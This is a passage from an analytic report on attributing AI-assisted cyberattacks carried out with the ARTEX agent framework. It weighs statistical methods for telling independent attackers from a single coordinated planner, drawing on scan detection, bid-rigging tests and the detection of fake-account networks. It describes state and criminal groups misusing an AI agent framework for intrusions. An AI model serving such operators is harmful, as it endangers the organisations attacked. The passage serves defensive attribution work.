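
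CrowdStrike made a separate inference when it named the group. It linked the controller to infrastructure that Vapor Panda already used, according to Robinson & Cole's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). If that link is wrong, the 200 targets still had one controller, but it belonged to someone else.

### What a count of consoles can't tell you

On 5 November Censys reported that 1,465 hosts (machines on the internet) had a publicly accessible ARTEX console, the web page from which a user directs the agents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that about 650 of these hosts were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which left roughly 815 deployments that looked distinct. A week later, the FBI's notice mentioned more than 1,600 consoles. None of these figures can be read as the number of attackers.

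Some consoles do not belong to attackers. Silas Cutler, the Censys researcher who counted them, said authorised security testers may run some, according to UA.News' *Over 800 exposed Artex systems found online*. Students, journalists and curious programmers may run others. Only 155 of the hosts (10.6%) also ran another program that Censys classes as a threat, and even that isn't a count of criminals, because the category includes an ordinary scanning tool by ARTEX's developer.

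One operator can also run several consoles, or replace one every week so that each new address looks like another user, and several people can share a console. ARTEX doesn't need to be open to the internet, so careful operators will be missing from the count.

The figure of 815 also leaves out whoever owned the two blocks, because it subtracts both blocks completely. If each block had one owner and every other host had its own, there would be 817 owners. If the blocks held 650 unrelated customers, there would be 1,465. "Distinct-looking" servers also aren't necessarily separately owned, since one person can set up two servers differently, and two strangers who keep the default settings will have servers that look the same.

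A rough calculation shows how far the number of attackers could be from either figure. If a third of the 815 consoles belong to testers and other harmless users, and attackers have two consoles each on average, the rest belong to about 270 attackers. If the scan also missed half of all attackers, the total is about 540. Nobody has measured any of these guesses, and changing one changes the answer. Vapor Panda needed only one console for more than 200 targets, so the number of consoles is also a poor guide to harm.

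The number of software versions doesn't help much either, because one programmer can make several and many attackers can use the same one. Another security company, Infrawatch, found more than 130 variants (modified copies of the code) of ARTEX in November. Infrawatch also saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply in early November, but by then ARTEX had been in the news for a month, and some of the new users may just have wanted to see what it did.

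Variants are more useful for comparing two intrusions. If all 130 variants were equally common and an operator kept the same one 60% of the time, a match would have a likelihood ratio of about 78. If half of all attackers used the original version, a match on that version would have a ratio of only 1.6. An agency that records only "ARTEX" in its incident files can't tell these cases apart.

### Who owns the two blocks

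The 650 machines may have identical configurations because a single operator set them all up, because a hosting company sold servers with ARTEX already installed, or because a security company set out hundreds of decoys to attract attackers.

When servers share a configuration, an inexpensive first check is to rent a new server from the same hosting company. If the new server has the same configuration, the match comes from the company's template and is not evidence of a common owner. Even some features that seem private can match for this reason. For example, machines copied from one template sometimes carry the same identifying key, even though they belong to different customers.

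Things that customers have to supply themselves would be stronger evidence. The hosting company could check whether one account pays for all the servers, although a reseller's customers would also appear under one account. Investigators with access to the machines could check whether the same administrator's key unlocks them, or whether they use the same account with an AI provider. They could also compare the consoles' targets. Six hundred consoles that divide up one list of targets and never attack the same organisation twice would be hard to explain as 600 separate customers.

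Attackers who share an AI account may be working independently. Of the ARTEX hosts that Censys found, 43 were running software for passing on or reselling access to language models. If one of these hosts resold access to 50 attackers, the AI provider might see all 50 as a single customer. Analysts using the provider's logs could then mistake them for one campaign if they didn't also compare the attackers' requests.

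Even if each block has a single owner, the two blocks may have different owners. Showing that they share an owner would take evidence linking them, such as a payment account or key that appears in both.

### How many campaigns there were

The only public links between the three October campaigns are the tool, the period and some of the AI models. The bank attacker and Vapor Panda both relied mainly on DeepSeek, but the FBI notice describes DeepSeek's models as the most common choice on attackers' ARTEX servers. If 60% of unconnected attackers use them, the match has a likelihood ratio of 1.4 in favor of a connection. However, the two had different controllers. The bank attacker wanted customer data to sell, while Vapor Panda went after foreign ministries, defense companies and telecoms providers. CrowdStrike treats the two as separate, and Storm-0940's activity as separate from Vapor Panda's.

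On 25 November Microsoft named six more groups as ARTEX users. Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon are Chinese, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are North Korean. The other two are Storm-0940 and Storm-3358. Infosecurity Magazine counts Storm-3358 among the Chinese state groups, but Freedom Bunker reports that Microsoft describes it as a financially motivated group based in Cambodia that had used ARTEX against banks since October. iTnews reports that Google's investigators had also seen extortion gangs use the framework.

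A single planner for the whole wave would have to direct Chinese and North Korean spies as well as people who rob banks. It is much more likely that a free and capable tool appeared in July and many groups picked it up. Microsoft wrote of "several distinct campaigns". Some of the Chinese groups may still have coordinated, as Salt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon had done before, or taken orders from the same office. The evidence from ARTEX neither supports that nor rules it out.

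The list of names is not a reliable count of operators either. CrowdStrike reported the unnamed bank attacker, Microsoft reported Storm-3358, and India's computer emergency team warned on 4 November about Crafty Falcon, a group using ARTEX against financial and cryptocurrency companies. These could be three operators, or one that three organisations noticed separately. Vapor Panda may be CrowdStrike's name for one of the Chinese groups on Microsoft's list, though presumably not Storm-0940. Comparing controllers and stolen files across the companies would answer most of these questions.

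Some of the most serious cases have no known operator. Three American intelligence agencies, among them the CIA, lost data to unidentified attackers who apparently used ARTEX, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*. An ARTEX attack also led the European Commission to shut down two staff applications, one for personnel records and one for medical claims. Other attackers used AntiFox, a clone of ARTEX, to steal logins for Amazon's cloud service. American officials suspect China-linked hackers and may be right about some of the government breaches, but the use of ARTEX barely supports that suspicion. An analyst should leave these incidents out of the three October campaigns until a controller, a stolen credential or some other private item connects them.

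## Targets that complement one another as evidence of one planner

An operator can rent a new server for each attack and leave nothing that connects the attacks. The victims' identities are much harder to hide, so the list of targets may be the only evidence left. Independent attackers tend to choose the same targets, because a bank with plenty of money and an old login page appeals to all of them. A single planner gains little from robbing that bank twice, and may also look for targets where the attacks would do more harm in combination than they would separately.

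Target complementarity means that a set of targets overlaps less than independent choices would, or does more harm in combination than the attacks would separately. Either can occur without the other. A thief who works down an alphabetical list of companies never repeats a target, but the companies are unrelated. An attacker who shuts down both hospitals in a valley has chosen a harmful combination, even if the targets overlap because a stranger attacks one of the hospitals in the same week.

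Low overlap between attackers' targets deserves attention because a common cause usually increases overlap. Newly discovered software flaws, news stories and popular tools all steer unconnected attackers towards the same victims, so they can't easily explain why attackers would avoid each other's targets.

### Counting overlaps

Suppose 60 attacks in the minister's file have no visible connection, and no organisation appears among them twice. If n independent attackers each choose one target, and each picks target i with probability p_i, any two of them pick the same target with probability Σp_i². There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of attackers, so

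expected coinciding pairs = n(n − 1)/2 × Σp_i²

Sixty attackers form 1,770 pairs. If each attacker independently picks one of 1,000 equally likely organisations, the chance that any given pair picks the same one, Σp_i², is 0.001, and the expected number of matching pairs is 1.77. If the number of matching pairs is treated as Poisson, the chance of no overlap is e^(−1.77), or about 17%, so a list of 60 different victims would be unremarkable.

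Real attackers prefer some targets to others. If these preferences raise Σp_i² to 0.005, the expected number of coinciding pairs is 8.85, and the Poisson formula puts the chance of no overlap at about 0.014%. The formula is approximate here because coincidences come in groups (if three attackers choose the same bank, that makes three coinciding pairs). If Σp_i² is about 0.005 because 50 of the 1,000 organisations attract just under half of the attackers, an exact calculation puts the chance of no overlap at nearly 0.03%, about twice the Poisson figure. The simplest check is to have a computer draw 60 targets with the estimated probabilities, count the repeats, and do this 100,000 times.

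The result depends heavily on Σp_i², which can be estimated from an earlier period but not from the 60 attacks, because a list without repeats makes every target look equally popular. If last year's file has 400 incidents, they form 79,800 pairs, and if 399 of those pairs share a target, the estimate is 0.005. This estimate will be too high if one gang hit the same companies repeatedly last year, and a normal quarter would then seem to have suspiciously few repeated targets.

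### Why strangers may avoid each other

Victims often fix a flaw after the first attack, and some intruders fix it themselves to keep rivals out. Later attackers then fail, so a list of successful break-ins shows few repeated targets.

A market can also divide up victims without a planner. Criminals who sell stolen access can charge more if they promise each buyer that nobody else will get it. The buyers' victims then don't overlap, just as if one planner had assigned them, even though each buyer has their own aims.

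Other overlaps are never recorded. A company that has reported one intrusion to the police may not notice a second, or may not bother to report it. A clerk who merges two reports about the same company into one incident also removes an overlap from the record.

If causes like these remove three quarters of the repeats, the expected number of repeats in the example with popular targets falls from 8.85 to 2.2. The chance of seeing none rises from roughly 0.01% to 11%. The likelihood ratio favoring a planner who never repeats a target over independent misusers then drops from about 7,000 to about 9.

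A patch stops break-ins but not attempts, so if patching explains the lack of repeat victims, analysts should find later attackers' failed attempts in the victims' logs. Patching can't explain a lack of repeat victims in crimes that need no software flaw, such as payroll fraud by telephone.

The formula also assumes that all attackers prefer the same targets. If each thief attacks only companies whose language they can write, thieves from different countries will rarely attack the same company, and the formula will predict too many overlaps. Low overlap that remains after all these checks is evidence of coordination, but not necessarily of a single planner, because the members of a loose collective may simply cross names off a shared list.

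### Scans divided among many machines

Network defenders have built and tested a detector based on low overlap between targets. Attackers often scan a network before breaking in, trying its addresses to see which services answer. *Coordinated Scan Detection* (Gates, 2009) deals with scans that one person divides among many machines, so that each machine checks only a small part of the network and attracts little notice. Gates reasoned that this person wants as much information as possible and learns nothing from checking an address twice, so the parts of the scan should fit together with little overlap.

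This resembles the set covering problem in mathematics, which is to cover a whole space with as few of the available sets as possible. Gates's algorithm starts with the smallest scan and keeps adding whichever scan overlaps least with those already in the group. If the total overlap gets too high, it removes the scan that overlaps most. It classifies the group as a coordinated scan if the group has at least two sources, covers enough of a continuous range of addresses, and has few gaps and little overlap within that range.

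To test the algorithm, Gates ran coordinated scans on an isolated network with two freely available tools and up to 100 machines. She then mixed each coordinated scan with 100 to 1,000 real scans that had reached American government networks in March 2005. The algorithm found 61 of the 87 coordinated scans (70%). In 47 cases it identified every machine involved and in another 14 nearly every one, but in the other 26 it found none.

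Detection depended mostly on how much of the network the scan covered. According to the equation Gates fitted to the results, a scan for two services by 50 machines has about an 80% chance of being detected if it covers 68% of the network and the data contain 500 unrelated scans. The chance falls to about 15% if the scan covers 10% of the network and the data contain 1,000 unrelated scans. Detection changed little when the machines repeated up to 20% of each other's targets.

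The algorithm also reported an average of 0.95 false groups per data set. Gates considered that a light burden for an administrator, who would have one extra group to look into. But it comes to about 83 false groups against 61 real ones, so a reported group was more likely to be false than real, even though every data set contained a real one. (Some of the false groups may have been genuine, since the traffic from 2005 could have included coordinated scans of its own.)

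This method would be harder to apply to the minister's 360 incidents. A scanner clearly wants to cover every address in some range, but nobody knows which organisations a hidden planner would want to cover, and 360 victims are a tiny fraction of most lists one could draw up. The method should work better where the obvious list of targets is short, such as all the water companies in one country.

### Password guessing on shared targets

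Gates's method can only group scans that another detector has already flagged, a weakness that Javed and Paxson (2013) pointed out in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*. They studied eight years of remote logins at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, looking for attackers who had spread their password guesses over many machines. Two failed logins from one machine look like an employee mistyping a password, so they started with the failure rate of the entire laboratory.

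The laboratory's own users failed about 7 of every 100 logins, and the number of failures varied more than it would have with a constant failure rate. A beta-binomial distribution, which lets the failure rate vary, fit these counts well. It plays the same role for a fixed number of tries as the negative binomial did for the payroll frauds. The detector subtracts 12 from the failures in each block of 100 logins, adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes 20. An attack that adds ten failures to every block raises the total by about five each time, so the alarm should come after about five blocks, or one day.

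The model predicts one false alarm in 3,720 blocks. At five blocks a day, that is one every two years, or about four in the whole period. Javed and Paxson give two a year and 16 in total, which appears to be a slip. When they ran the detector on data with the attackers removed, it still raised 12 alarms. Genuine users' failures therefore seem to have bunched together more than the model predicted, although the model fitted their overall spread well.

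After each alarm, Javed and Paxson set aside known users and looked for machines that had attacked the same servers or tried the same usernames. They found 99 suspicious periods and rejected nine as false alarms. In 62 of the remaining 90, the attacking machines shared a set of servers. In 25 they tried the same username, "root", and in three they had nothing obvious in common. Javed and Paxson merged the 90 periods into 35 campaigns.

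Most of these suspicious periods thus showed heavy overlap, the opposite of what Gates looked for. A scanner needs to check an address only once, but a password guesser can return to the same server thousands of times with a new guess. If the machines divided anything, it was probably the passwords, which the login records didn't contain. Before testing for low overlap, analysts therefore have to work out what a planner would count as a repeat. Ten attacks on one ministry don't duplicate effort if each one steals a different department's files.

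It is also uncertain how many of the 35 campaigns had a single operator. Javed and Paxson had no independent record of who was behind them, so they grouped machines by the servers they had targeted in common. Two strangers who had downloaded the same list of servers would have looked like partners. Almost any attacker would try the username "root", because it is the standard name of the administrator's account.

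A few campaigns left better evidence. In one, all 88 machines guessed passwords for the same six usernames, all of which existed at the laboratory. In another, the guessing at the laboratory and at a decoy server in Norway sped up, slowed down and paused in nearly the same pattern, with a delay between the two sites.

*NOD* (Abdollahi, Asadi and Ricci, 2026) describes a method that narrowed 89 million login attempts from 77,886 addresses down to 72 addresses with extreme combinations of volume, targets and usernames. Those 72 are a good place to start looking, but an address can be extreme by itself, so each could have a different, unconnected owner. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that tools for telling coincidence from coordination remain poorly specified.

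### Targets that do more harm together

To test for a joint effect, analysts need a harm function, a rule that scores any set of targets. A set has a joint effect if its score is higher than the sum of its members' separate scores.

Suppose a region has 40 hospitals in 20 pairs. If one hospital in a pair closes, the other takes its emergency patients. The harm function counts the pairs in which both hospitals are closed, so a single closure scores zero. Attackers close eight hospitals, including both hospitals in three pairs. If they had picked the eight at random, the expected number of complete pairs would be about 0.7, and the chance of three or more would be about 0.8%.

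When some hospitals are richer or easier to break into, analysts should compare the observed set of victims with random sets of hospitals that are equally attractive as individual targets, rather than with hospitals chosen purely at random. To build each random set, they replace every victim with a hospital of similar size, wealth and security, then score the new set in the same way as the real one. After 10,000 such sets, the p-value is roughly the share that score at least as high as the real set.

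Hospitals that back each other up are also likely to share a software supplier or a network connection, so one stolen password may open both. The random sets should therefore have the same number of victims per supplier as the real set. If the three pairs no longer look unusual, the shared supplier is enough to explain them. Where the records allow it, the comparison works better with every hospital the attackers tried to close, because failed attempts also show what they wanted.

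Analysts who choose the harm function after seeing the victims will see a plan in almost any set of them. The eight hospitals may lie on the same ambulance routes, depend on the same blood bank, or serve districts that vote for the same party. Each possible link adds a chance of a false alarm, and an analyst with a map of the victims can consider dozens in a few minutes. Any 60 organisations in a modern economy will also share some suppliers or customers.

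The best source of a harm function is a document written before the attacks, such as a health ministry's emergency plan that lists which hospitals must not close at the same time. If none exists, analysts can choose the function using attacks from the first half of the quarter and test it on those from the second half.

The drawback of this discipline is that the function may not match what the planner wanted. A planner seeking computing power, for example, may do little damage to patients. If the planner is an AI, investigators may have no idea what it is trying to achieve, and then they have nothing sensible to score. The overlap test assumes only that the planner would rather not waste effort.

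### Lessons from bid rigging

Economists face a similar problem when they try to detect collusion among construction firms bidding for public contracts. Honest firms' bids move together because their costs do. In a cartel, the members agree on who will win, and the others may submit high "phantom" bids to create the appearance of competition. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, derived conditions that bids must satisfy in a model of fair competition. One is conditional independence, which means nothing in one firm's bid should help predict another's after allowing for everything the firms publicly know about each other's costs. Another is exchangeability, which means a firm's bid should depend on its own and its rivals' costs but not on who those rivals are.

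Bajari and Ye applied both to contracts for seal coating, a treatment that extends the life of a road, in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. They predicted each bid from the firm's distance to the site, its workload, its experience in the state, and the distance and spare capacity of its rivals. The difference between the bid and the prediction is called the residual. If r is the correlation between two firms' residuals over n shared auctions, then

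z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] × √(n − 3)

is beyond ±1.96 only about one time in 20 when the firms are independent. Firms 2 and 4, as the data set numbers them, met in 67 auctions. Their correlation was −0.52, so z was −4.7. When one bid higher than expected, the other tended to bid lower.

Four of the 23 pairs of firms failed this test at the 5% level, when about one would be expected to fail by chance. In three of those four pairs, the two firms had seldom bid against each other, so only the pair of firms 2 and 4 remained. Firms 2 and 5 passed this test but failed the test of exchangeability.

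An agency could do the same with targets. It would predict how likely each suspected group is to attack each organisation, based on the organisation's size, wealth, language and known flaws, and then compare the groups' residuals (the differences between actual and predicted attacks). A negative correlation would mean that two groups avoid each other's targets more than their separate interests explain. A positive correlation more often means that the analysts left a relevant factor out of the prediction.

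Bajari and Ye had that experience themselves. Their first version had no measure of a firm's experience in each state, and many pairs failed. When they described the pattern to contractors, the contractors immediately said that a firm's knowledge of a state's regulations mattered. But they couldn't explain the results for firms 2 and 4 or firms 2 and 5. To account for the negative correlation, a missing cost would have to go up for firm 2 whenever it went down for firm 4, and Bajari and Ye couldn't think of one that would.

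Even so, they didn't conclude that the firms had colluded. They asked two industry veterans what profit margins were realistic, then calculated the margins each explanation implied. Collusion required margins far above what the veterans found plausible, so competition came out with a probability close to 1. That result relies heavily on two people's judgement, but it shows how other evidence can outweigh a suspicious pattern. An agency that suspects a planner should likewise ask whether the money and computing power involved make sense.

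These tests work only if circumstances change. Bajari and Ye proved that if the public facts about costs never vary, a cartel that leaves out some firms can look exactly like honest firms with different costs. Similarly, attacks whose targets don't overlap could come from independent attackers with different preferences. A new security flaw helps to distinguish independent attackers from coordinated ones. If the flaw suddenly makes one company an easy victim, several independent attackers should target it. If this happens to ten companies, and each time only one of the suspected groups shows any interest, the groups may well have divided the companies between them.

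A clever cartel can pass both tests, for example by having every firm in the market work out its honest bid and submit 10% more. Bajari and Ye knew of no real cartel that had deliberately done so, though a cartel that succeeded might never have been discovered. A planner could similarly add a few duplicate attacks as decoys, if it has the resources to spare.

Harrington (2004), in *Detecting Cartels*, treats a failed test of competition as a reason to look harder, because the failure is evidence only against the model of competition tested. Cartels are also rare enough that even a market with every feature that favors collusion probably doesn't contain one. American courts usually want some evidence that the firms coordinated, as well as the economic analysis. *Missing Bids* notes that such tests can also help by encouraging cartel members to confess in exchange for leniency.

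Unusual targets also seem most useful to an agency at the preliminary stage, when it is deciding which incidents deserve an expensive search of server records and AI providers' logs.

### Targets that escaped

The organisations that nobody attacked can be informative too. If accounting firms normally suffer 2% of attacks, about seven of the 360 incidents should have involved one. The chance that none would is about 0.07%. But if analysts noticed the gap by checking 50 sectors, each with a 2% share of attacks, the chance that at least one sector would have no incidents is about 3.4%.

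Sectors can also be missing from the incident records for ordinary reasons. Some rarely report attacks. Others have better defenses, and attackers may pass them over, as Vapor Panda's operator did when looking for machines without CrowdStrike's sensor. Thieves often avoid companies in their own country so that the local police have no reason to look for them.

A planner would presumably spare whatever it depends on. Suppose 60 intruders all leave one small hosting company alone, even though it has the same flaw as its competitors, many of which are broken into. The intruders may rent their servers there, which would be a good reason to investigate the company's customers. But they could still be 60 strangers who each decided separately not to attack a company they rely on.

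Auditors, courts and incident response firms may have little worth stealing, but a planner might still target them because damaging them makes every other attack harder to investigate. The Ivanti attacks show how easily an investigator could see such a plan where none existed. The known victims included the Dutch Data Protection Authority and the Dutch Council for the Judiciary, which together look like targets chosen to weaken oversight. But both were exposed to the same flaws as organisations in many other sectors, and public bodies are probably more likely than private companies to announce a breach. It would be more useful for investigators to compare the share of oversight bodies among all exposed organisations with their share among all victims, including those that did not disclose a breach.

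The order of attacks can add evidence. Suppose six incident response firms were broken into, and a client of each was attacked in the same quarter. If the order within each pair was random, the chance that all six firms were hit before their clients is 1 in 64. Even if all six were hit first, the intruders may only have wanted the clients' passwords, which such firms sometimes hold. That would connect each firm's break-in to the attack on its client, but it wouldn't show that anyone meant to obstruct an investigation.

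Gaining from the attacks is weak evidence of having planned them, because a large wave of attacks always helps somebody, including the victims' competitors and the companies that sell security software. If a planner would certainly benefit, and a third of innocent suspects would too, then a suspect's gain has a likelihood ratio of only 3. Looking for beneficiaries after the attacks has the same flaw as choosing the harm function afterwards. Someone may also pick targets to throw suspicion on a rival, much as the makers of Olympic Destroyer copied a header from Lazarus.

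A benefit is much better evidence of a single planner if somebody prepared for it. If a trader bet against the shares of eight companies on Monday, and attackers hit those eight and no other listed company on Tuesday, the trader very probably knew the list of targets beforehand. Investigators could then find out who else had it.

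## Finding coordinated groups among online accounts

Investigators can compare two social media accounts in far more detail than two break-ins, because an account may share hundreds of links and posts, while a break-in leaves them with one victim and a few dates. Platforms have used such comparisons for years to find and remove networks of fake accounts, and researchers have used the removed accounts to measure how well the methods work. Fraudsters use fake accounts too, and some of the mistakes researchers found would be just as easy to make with the minister's 360 incidents.

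### What platforms remove, and on what evidence

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as networks of accounts and pages that work together and use false identities to mislead people. A shorter definition on Meta's website adds that the network aims to manipulate public debate and that fake accounts are central to it. The behaviour has to be both coordinated and inauthentic, which excludes campaigners who agree to post the same slogan at noon under their own names, as well as a man who deceives people alone with one false profile. The rule applies whatever the accounts say, even if it is true. Gleicher (2020), then Facebook's head of security policy, acknowledged in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* that there are grey areas between acceptable and deceptive behaviour.

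Meta removes each network as a whole, because operators can rebuild more easily when they lose accounts one at a time. According to its *Security* page, Meta has carried out more than 200 takedowns since 2017, including some for espionage and harassment. Under this policy, it is important to identify correctly which accounts and pages belong to a network, since all those included are removed on the same day.

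Meta says it found the influence networks in its 2026 report through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. All of them used generative AI in some form, but Meta believes that operators can't completely hide these other traces. An Iranian network tried to hide them by using proxy addresses and clean devices, so that its accounts would share little infrastructure. Meta removed it anyway and attributed it to people in Iran, but didn't publish the evidence for the link. Outsiders can check some of Meta's other conclusions using the website addresses and similar indicators it shares from its investigations, but they can't see who logged in from where.

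A takedown also doesn't show how many campaigns there were. Meta removed 1,263 accounts and pages belonging to a network in Israel that criticised election candidates in France, opposed the government in Angola and spread partisan content in Togo. Meta thinks one company ran the network for several clients, which would make it one operator with several campaigns. Two Russian operations that Meta describes separately, Doppelganger and a network run by the state-linked organisation ANO Dialog, had hired the same contractor. An analyst who had found only the contractor's accounts could easily have mistaken the two operations for one.

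AI providers can see text being written, which social networks can't. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces posts by six different accounts on X, all matching a batch of comments that one ChatGPT account had generated. The posts looked to readers on X like the work of six people, but OpenAI could see from its logs that they came from one user. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked for code to automate logins on several platforms, and who had ChatGPT polish work reports discussing the operation's security, documents that few outsiders would ever see.

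OpenAI bans accounts in "clusters", and it doesn't merge clusters just because they come from the same country. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters, both probably Chinese. In August the company banned a cluster in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). A Chinese influence operator in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) used more than one AI model, as did the suspect in the Korean bank attacks, so OpenAI's logs probably held only part of the operator's work.

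### The protest that Facebook cancelled

On 31 July 2018 Facebook removed 32 pages and accounts that it believed were a network of fake identities. One of the pages, Resisters, had created an event for a protest in Washington that August against a far-right rally. Facebook said the administrators of five legitimate pages had joined as co-hosts and were posting information about transport and meeting places. More than 600 people had said they would attend. Facebook deleted the event along with the network. Local activists objected that they were organising a real protest and had lost the event page they used to publicise it.

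Facebook may well have been right about Resisters, but it was wrong to treat the event as the network's property because a fake page had created it. By then most of the hosts, and presumably most of the people planning to attend, were genuine. This was a false merge, and the category of coordinated inauthentic behaviour made it easy, because the protest was coordinated and part of it was inauthentic. But the coordination that mattered to those 600 people was among real activists, and the evidence about who controlled one page had no bearing on them.

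The same problem can arise whenever operators work inside real movements, as they still do. The Iranian network posted in local activists' Facebook groups, and several of the Russian networks promoted authentic news articles. If investigators define a network by who shared what, they will include some of the people the operator was trying to reach.

### From shared links to clusters

Outsiders can usually see only public posts, so they look for accounts that do the same things. When two accounts act on the same item, for instance by sharing the same link, they call this a co-action. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure and then improve on it in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior integrating evidence from multiple indicators*.

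The analyst first lists how often each account used each item, then gives rare items more weight:

weight = times used × ln(1 + number of accounts / number of accounts that used the item)

Among 10,000 accounts, a link that 5,000 of them shared has a weight of ln 3, or about 1.1, while a link that only ten shared has a weight of about 6.9. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights, which is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if their lists are proportional. Suppose two accounts have each shared one popular link and one rare one. Their similarity is about 0.02 if only the popular link is the same, and about 0.98 if only the rare link is the same.

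Next, the analyst builds a network by linking each pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds some threshold. Finally, a clustering program divides the network into groups whose members have many links between them.

This procedure will produce a group from almost any data. Among 1,000 accounts that have never influenced each other, there are 499,500 pairs, and some will be more alike than others by luck. If the analyst keeps the most similar 0.2% of pairs, the network has about 1,000 lines. Even if those lines fall at random, they will connect about 800 of the accounts into a single cluster. A stricter threshold makes the cluster smaller, but some set of accounts will always be the most similar.

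Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) note in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* that clustering programs divide even random networks into groups. They also note that modularity, the usual measure of how well a network separates into groups, can be high for a random network, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the groups are real. There is also no agreed threshold for similarity or for how close in time two actions must be.

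### Congress as a suspected disinformation campaign

Real communities aren't random either, which makes coordinated groups harder to identify. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) compared ten operations that Twitter had attributed to states or other organised sources with four legitimate groups: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academic and professional security researchers, and randomly chosen users. Vargas and colleagues built co-action networks for each day and week, measured their size and how tightly they were connected, and trained a program to recognise the operations.

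An F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that get flagged) into one number, with 1 as perfect. The program scored 0.98 on future activity by operations it had trained on. On operations and communities it had never seen, with one operation for every three legitimate groups, its best score was 0.71, and 40% of its alarms were false. With one operation for every nine legitimate groups, F1 fell to 0.40 and about 72% of the alarms were false. Operations are presumably much rarer than that on a real platform.

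Several of the false alarms are easy to explain. Members of Congress looked like a disinformation campaign around the State of the Union address in February 2019, and British members of parliament did on Remembrance Sunday. Each group was responding to a single event, and some members had probably coordinated openly with party colleagues. But when Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days with the most frequent errors, they found such an event for only three.

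### What control accounts changed

The best-known correction of this kind concerns coordination between countries. In *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied accounts that Twitter had removed and disclosed as state-backed. They reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among the operations of thirteen states, with case studies of Cuba and Venezuela and of Russia and Iran. If that were right, national campaigns that looked separate would have been partly a joint effort.

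In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) asked how much interaction to expect without coordination. For 26 campaigns from 16 countries, they had control accounts from ordinary users who posted about the same topics in the same period. When they counted interactions between different states' operations without using the controls, they also saw apparent ties, such as between Qatar's operation and the one run from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates.

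They then gave each account a score for how much it favoured another state's accounts:

score = (share of the account's retweets that went to them) × (those retweets / number of posts they had published)

An account with ten retweets, five of which are from an operation with 50 posts, scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. An account with 1,000 retweets, five of which are from an operation with 5,000 posts, scores 0.005 × 0.001 = 0.000005. Pantè and colleagues also calculated these scores for replies, and compared accounts from different states on shared hashtags, links, retweets and wording. In each case, they tested whether the operations' accounts tended to have higher values than the controls.

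None of the 197 tests was significant. For Egypt and the UAE with Qatar, the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies, so the controls could easily have produced the apparent ties. The lowest p-value among the nine pairings listed as potentially coordinated was 0.39.

This removes most of the evidence for cooperation between the states, though it can't prove there was none. The test compares all the accounts on each side, so a few dozen cooperating accounts among the 3,898 from Egypt and the UAE might not change the result. Pantè and colleagues also chose controls by their hashtags, which may have made the comparison too broad or too narrow, and they had no controls for some known operations.

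### Shuffling the items

Control accounts aren't always available, and they don't show whether a particular pair is unusual. Silva and colleagues therefore compare each pair with a null model. They list which account used which item, then shuffle the items while keeping the accounts fixed. This preserves each account's activity and each item's popularity but removes any link between particular accounts and particular items. To save computing time, they approximate the shuffle by drawing items at random in proportion to their popularity. They repeat this 100,000 times for each combination of activity levels, and the p-value is the share of simulated pairs at least as similar as the real one.

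Under this null model, the similarity expected by chance depends heavily on how active the accounts are. Two accounts that each used ten hashtags typically have a similarity of about 0.2, while two that each used 500 typically exceed 0.9. In data from a Cuban operation, Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts with the same similarity, about 0.74, which a fixed threshold would have treated the same. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, meaning that the more active accounts were less alike than chance would normally make them.

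To rank accounts, Silva and colleagues combined the p-values for retweets, hashtags and links, and then combined the results across each account's partners. They tested eight ways of combining the p-values on nine operations and scored each by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen account from the operation ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen control. The best method, which multiplies all the p-values together, had a mean AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random ranking.

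| Operation | AUC of the best variant overall |
|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 0.93 |
| UAE | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 0.63 |
| Iran 1 | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 0.34 |

The scores behind the average range from perfect to worse than chance. On Iran 6, six of the eight variants scored below 0.5, so the ordinary accounts usually looked more coordinated than the operation did. Silva and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that their null model ignores topics and communities, which would make fans of the same singer or members of the same party look suspiciously alike. An investigator with a new case has no labels, so they can't tell whether it resembles Venezuela 1 or Iran 6.

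The scores also cover only accounts that posted enough to compare. Silva and colleagues required at least ten posts with a given kind of item and at least ten different items that other accounts had also used. About half of the operations' 9,800 accounts met both requirements, but only about 4% of the 142,000 controls did. Roughly half of the ranked accounts therefore belonged to the operations, and for the UAE 86% did. This makes it much easier to fill a list of suspects with operation accounts than it would be on a whole platform.

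### Four definitions of chance

Silva and colleagues test whether two accounts share suspiciously many items, ignoring timing. Iannucci and colleagues take the shared items as given and test whether the accounts acted on them suspiciously close together in time. For each item, they measure the average time from one account's action to the other's next one. They then redraw the timestamps at random 100 times and calculate a p-value from how often the redrawn gap is as short as the real one. Finally, they combine the p-values from all of a pair's shared items into one.

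How one redraws the times depends on what one regards as chance, and Iannucci and colleagues tried four answers on 26 operations and seven kinds of action, such as reposting, replying and using a hashtag. They turned each pair's p-value into a score:

score = −ln(p) − 1

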